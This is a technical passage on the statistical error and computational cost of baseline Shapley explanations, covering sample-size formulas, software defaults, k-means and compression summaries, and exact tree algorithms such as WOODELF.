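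If the first explanation is right, ABS is fast only when the data set is small. At 5.5 microseconds per row, 100,000 baselines would take about 75 minutes for a single Boston target, and the time would grow almost exactly in proportion to n from there.

### The error from a random sample of baselines

Suppose we can't afford all n baselines and draw B of them at random. Let σ be the standard deviation of a feature's baseline Shapley values over the training set, for one target. If we draw with replacement, the average of the B shares has the standard error behind Merrick and Taly's confidence intervals:

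σ / √B

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many baselines, whatever the size of the training set.

In the bicycle model, the hour's shares had a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. To estimate the hour's average share to within 5 rentals, with 95% confidence, we need

B = (1.96 × 130 / 5)² ≈ 2,600

baselines. Estimating it to within 1 rental takes about 65,000.

Drawing without replacement is a little better, because no baseline appears twice. The standard error is then

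(σ / √B) × √[(n − B) / (n − 1)]

which falls to zero when B = n. We can check this on the running example, where the shares of feature 1 against the three training points are 3, 2 and −5, and σ is 3.56. With two baselines, the formula gives 1.78. The three possible pairs of baselines give averages of 2.5, −1 and −1.5. The correct average is 0, and the root mean square of these three errors is also 1.78.

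The number of baselines needed therefore depends on σ, which differs between features even within one explanation. In the running example, feature 2 has a share of 3 against every baseline, so a single baseline gives its ABS value exactly. A trial run with a modest number of baselines estimates σ for each feature, and the formula then gives the number needed.

### How explanations of a hospital model varied

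Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured the error on records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions, in 3,958 of which the patient died. They trained a small neural network on 70% of the records to predict these deaths and explained its predictions for the other 13,476. For each of several background sizes from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random sets of training points and repeated the explanations with each set.

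They used DeepExplainer, SHAP's faster method for neural networks, instead of KernelSHAP. DeepExplainer doesn't sample coalitions, so the differences between runs came only from the baselines. The table gives the variance of each share's absolute size between runs, summed over all the patients:

| Variable | 100 baselines | 500 baselines | 1,000 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platelet count | 325 | 49 | 23 |
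| Systolic blood pressure | 271 | 44 | 24 |
| Age | 153 | 22 | 11 |
| Heart rate | 27 | 9 | 5 |
| All 21 variables | 1,657 | 256 | 130 |

Since the standard error is σ/√B, the variance should be proportional to 1/B. The total variance halves between 500 and 1,000 baselines, as expected. It falls by a factor of 6.5 instead of 5 between 100 and 500, but this difference may be due to chance because there were only 100 runs at each size.

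Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables in each run by the total size of their shares over all the patients. Averaging over 13,476 patients doesn't remove the error from drawing the baselines at random, because every patient in a run has the same baselines.

To compare two rankings, they split each into quarters and used two scores. The Jaccard index is the number of variables in the same quarter of both rankings, divided by the number in that quarter of at least one. Its average rose from 0.868 with 100 baselines to 0.924 with 1,000. The other score, adapted from BLEU, a measure of machine translation, is based on how often neighbouring variables in one ranking are also neighbours, in the same order, in the other. It rose from 0.432 to 0.644.

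The BLEU score is sensitive to small changes in order. If a quarter contains three variables and two neighbours swap, no pair matches and the score is 0. The low values therefore show that neighbours often swapped, while the Jaccard index shows that most variables stayed in the same quarter. Both scores were lower in the middle of the ranking than at the ends. Even with 1,000 baselines, the BLEU score was 0.476 in the second quarter and 0.818 in the last. Readers can put some trust in a claim that a variable is among the most important, but much less in a claim that it ranks eighth rather than ninth.

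Yuan and colleagues advise using as many baselines as possible, and even considering the whole training set. To predict the running time, they suggest timing a run with 100 baselines and scaling up in proportion. For their 31,442 training points, that means multiplying the time by about 314. The Boston timings suggest that this rule can overestimate the running time for small data sets. If the fixed overhead of a call explains those timings, a run with 506 baselines would take 1.8 times as long as a run with 100, not five times.

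The study covers only one data set and one network, and it does not determine the best number of baselines. However, its results agree with the formula, which applies to any model.

### What the software recommends and what it does

According to the documentation of SHAP's KernelSHAP function, the background data can be the whole training set for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests a single reference point or a k-means summary. An example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations* uses 455 training points as baselines. With that many, the software prints a warning about slower run times and suggests a random sample or a k-means summary.

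For tree models, the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. Alibi's documentation reports a recommendation of 200 to 1,000 and adds that the sample must cover the whole range of the data. The documentation of the R package kernelshap describes 50 to 500 rows as typical.

We can use the hour's share in the bicycle model to see what these sizes mean. The average share was 3 rentals.

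| Number of baselines | Where the number comes from | 95% margin of error for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | lower end of SHAP's range for trees | ±25 |
| 200 | default in kernelshap | ±18 |
| 500 | upper end of kernelshap's range | ±11 |
| 1,000 | upper end of SHAP's range for trees | ±8 |

None of these sizes would reliably give the correct sign for the hour's average share. The temperature's average share was 47, so they would get its sign right much more often if its shares vary less.

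Users may also get fewer baselines than they supply. One of SHAP's general functions for filling in absent features keeps at most 100 rows by default and samples from any larger data set. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reports that SHAP uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background data set. However, a SHAP developer wrote in a GitHub discussion that the function for tree models should print a warning but use every row.

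Anyone who wants ABS can check this by comparing the average prediction that the software reports as the starting point of its explanations with the mean prediction over the training set. For ABS, the two must be equal. In the running example, the reported value should be 5, but it would be 0.5 if the software had used only the first two training points.

If the user supplies no background data, kernelshap draws a random sample of 200 rows from the cases being explained. The explanation of one case can then depend on which other cases the user explains with it. According to ModelOriented's release notes, setting the random seed did not control this draw until September 2025, so running the same program twice could give different baselines and different shares.

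Earlier versions of the package also reported standard errors of zero whenever they evaluated every coalition. These zeros were correct for the chosen baselines, but did not include the error from choosing those baselines. With 200 random baselines, the hour's share would still have a standard error of about 9 rentals.

The computation needed to evaluate every coalition grows quickly with the number of features, and ModelOriented advises against doing so for more than ten. With ten features and 200 baselines, explaining one target takes 204,400 model outputs. If the baselines are a training set of 100,000 points, it takes about 102 million.

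### What a k-means summary loses

A k-means summary divides the training points into K groups and replaces each group with its average. Each average is weighted by the size of its group. With K = 1, this is the mean baseline, which can give the wrong shares for a nonlinear model.

In the running example, two groups are already much better than one. We put (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) in the first group, which has an average of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a weight of ⅔. The second group contains only (4, 2, 3), so its average is that point, and its weight is ⅓.

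| Baselines | φ₁ | φ₂ | φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.625 | 3.125 | 2 |
| (4, 2, 3) | −5 | 3 | −4 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.083 | 3.083 | 0 |
| Mean baseline | 0.667 | 3.667 | 0 |
| ABS | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The errors in φ₁ and φ₂ fall from 2/3 to 1/12. As before, each error is half of the lost covariance between features 1 and 2. The mean baseline loses all of that covariance, which is 4/3. The two averages keep the 7/6 that comes from differences between the groups and lose only the 1/6 that comes from differences within them.

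A summary generally loses the effect of variation within each group. Nothing is lost if the model is linear in the absent features across a group, because the group's average output then equals the output for its average point. For example, the term 1.5|x₂| bends only at zero, so two groups that divide at zero give its exact share, while one group gives a large error. A summary can be less accurate for a decision tree, because the tree's output changes abruptly at a threshold and a group's average may fall on the opposite side of the threshold from most of the group.

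The averages can also be unrealistic, like the mean Titanic passenger. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using k-means only to find groups, such as older men, and then using real people from those groups as baselines.

### Choosing a small set of representative rows

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, also keep real rows, but they select a small set that resembles the whole data set as closely as possible. They call this "compress then explain". The selection algorithm, kernel thinning, searches for a subset with a small maximum mean discrepancy from the full data. This discrepancy is the largest difference, across a large family of smooth functions, between a function's average over the subset and its average over all the data.

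This suits ABS because every v(S) is an average over the baselines. If all smooth functions have nearly the same average over the subset as over the full data, the model's outputs at the hybrid points should too. Baniecki and colleagues derive a bound on the error in v(S) that is proportional to the discrepancy. The selection doesn't involve the model or the target, so the same subset can be used for every explanation.

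They tested this on neural networks, treating the explanation computed with the full validation set as correct. The subsets contained about √n rows, such as 32 out of 1,000 or 128 out of 20,000, and they repeated each test 33 times. Compared with random samples of the same size, compression reduced KernelSHAP's average error by 38% to 40% on a reoffending dataset, two credit datasets and a simulated dataset. The results also varied about half as much between repetitions.

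Random sampling would need 2.8 times as many baselines to reduce the error by 40%, according to the formula σ/√B. This agrees with Baniecki and colleagues' overall finding that compression often matches the accuracy of a random sample two to three times as large.

Selecting 128 baselines from 20,000 rows took less than a second on a personal computer. Running KernelSHAP on about 9,000 cases with 128 baselines took 30 minutes, while the full calculation took around 30 hours. In a smaller test, the calculation took 30 times as long with about 1,000 baselines as with 32, so the time grew almost in proportion to the number of baselines, unlike in the Boston run.

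Baniecki and colleagues also tried k-medoids, a relative of k-means that uses real data points as cluster centres. It often gave larger errors than compression and didn't consistently represent the data better than random sampling. This is a reason for caution about the k-means summaries that SHAP recommends, although the two methods differ.

Compression relies on a measure of distance between rows, which is hard to define for categories such as occupation. It also treats all smooth functions alike, so it may leave out a rare kind of baseline that matters greatly for one model, such as the people with large capital gains in the income example.

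A fixed rule for selecting baselines makes manipulation harder. Someone who draws random background sets can try many seeds and publish the explanation they like best. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that compression could reduce this risk because its results vary less. ABS leaves no such choice once the training set is fixed.

### Drawing a new baseline each time

KernelSHAP uses the same baselines for every coalition. With 100 baselines, adding coalitions can't reduce the standard error below σ/10. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's joint sampling avoids this limit by drawing a new baseline with each ordering of the features. SHAP includes a version of this method called SamplingExplainer, which its documentation recommends over KernelSHAP for large background data. The background data can be the whole training set, even a large one, because SamplingExplainer only samples from it.

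With 12 features and 100 baselines, KernelSHAP's default of 2,072 coalitions requires 207,200 model outputs. Joint sampling uses two outputs per round, so that many outputs allow about 8,600 rounds for each feature. Its standard error is then τ/93, where τ is the standard deviation of the difference recorded in one round. KernelSHAP's standard error is at least σ/10, even if its coalitions cause no error. Joint sampling is therefore more accurate unless τ is more than nine times σ.

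The variance τ² is the sum of σ², which comes from the baselines, and the variance that comes from the order of the features. For feature 1 in the running example, τ² is 16.3 and σ² is 12.7, so the baselines account for most of the variance, and τ is only 1.1 times σ. KernelSHAP has the advantage when a feature's share depends strongly on the order but hardly on the baseline. For feature 2, σ is zero, so KernelSHAP with all the coalitions needs only one baseline.

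Joint sampling gives only an estimate, however. An exact ABS value for a black box still takes n outputs for every coalition.

### Exact averages for tree models

Knowing a model's structure can remove most of this computation. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's ABS value is its function's value at the target minus that function's average over the training points. In 2024, ModelOriented added a function to kernelshap for such models. It gives the same results as the general method and is far faster.

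Tree ensembles need a cleverer algorithm. Nadel and Wettenstein's method, WOODELF, calculates exact averages over millions of baselines. It treats a tree as a sum over its leaves, since each input ends up in exactly one leaf and gets that leaf's value. Whether a hybrid point reaches a given leaf depends only on the splits along the path to it. For simplicity, suppose that each split on the path uses a different feature. There are four possibilities at each split:

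| Target's value follows the path | Baseline's value follows the path | Condition for reaching the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | the feature is in the coalition |
| no | yes | the feature is absent |
| yes | yes | none |
| no | no | no hybrid point reaches the leaf |

Nadel and Wettenstein give an example in which a leaf has the value 4 and the path to it requires an age under 55, sugar of at least 75 and cholesterol under 210. The target has an age of 35, sugar of 60 and cholesterol of 200, and the baseline has 60, 80 and 180. A hybrid of the two reaches the leaf only if its age comes from the target and its sugar from the baseline. Cholesterol can come from either, because both values are under 210.

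This is a very simple game, and its Shapley values have a short formula. If p features have to be present and q have to be absent, and the leaf has the value w, then

- each feature that has to be present gets w / [p × C(p + q, p)]
- each feature that has to be absent gets −w / [q × C(p + q, q)]

Here p and q are both 1, so age gets 4/2 = 2 and sugar gets −2. The usual definition gives the same values. Age adds 4 if it joins before sugar and nothing if it joins after, which averages to 2. Sugar subtracts 4 if it joins after age and changes nothing if it joins first, which averages to −2.

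WOODELF saves work by grouping the baselines. All baselines with the same pattern of yes and no answers at the splits along a path give the same shares for that leaf. A path with six splits has only 64 possible patterns, however many baselines there are. WOODELF counts the training points with each pattern once, then calculates the average shares for every possible target pattern. To explain a target, it finds the target's pattern at each leaf and looks up the result. The work therefore grows with the number of baselines plus the number of targets, not their product.

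PLTreeShap, an algorithm from 2023, already scaled this way, but WOODELF was faster in Nadel and Wettenstein's tests. In the largest test, they explained 3.0 million records of network traffic against 4.9 million baselines, about 15 trillion pairs. The model had 127 features and 100 trees of depth six. WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. PLTreeShap took 44 minutes, and they estimate that the SHAP software would take eight years.

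The number of patterns doubles with each additional split, so WOODELF's preparation time grows quickly with tree depth D, roughly as 3ᴰ. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this to roughly 2ᴰ by exploiting regularities in the tables of shares, and processes one leaf at a time to save memory.

They tested the new version on data about payment fraud with 397 features. All 472,432 training points served as baselines, so the results are ABS values, and they explained 118,108 further cases. These are the times on an ordinary processor for ensembles of 100 trees:

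| Depth of the trees | SHAP software (estimated) | WOODELF | WOODELF-HD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 33 days | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 9 | 61 days | 84 seconds | 47 seconds |
| 12 | 97 days | 58 minutes | 104 seconds |
| 15 | 134 days | 36 hours (estimated) | 285 seconds |
| 18 | 173 days | out of memory | 24 minutes |
| 21 | 209 days | out of memory | 3 hours |

Wettenstein and colleagues estimated the SHAP software's running times by timing it with ten baselines and scaling up to the full training set. If those short runs included some fixed overhead, as the Boston run may have, the estimates are too high. Even if they are ten times too high, the SHAP software would still take more than three days for the shallowest trees.

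These results contain no sampling error of either kind. A model with 397 features has 2³⁹⁷ coalitions, too many to list, but each leaf depends on no more features than there are splits on its path. shapiq also includes an exact method for trees with background data, and it can calculate the joint effects of groups of features.

Users of tree models may need to check which average they are getting, because SHAP's function for trees can also run without background data. In that case, at a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the proportion of training points that took each one. Those proportions describe only the points that reached that split, whereas ABS uses all the training points, so the shares can differ.

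Wettenstein and colleagues note that a study of 38 data sets found the best maximum depth for XGBoost to be around 13, a depth their method handles in minutes. The computation their method needs still grows exponentially with depth. They leave open whether an algorithm can avoid this while keeping computation proportional to the number of baselines plus the number of targets.
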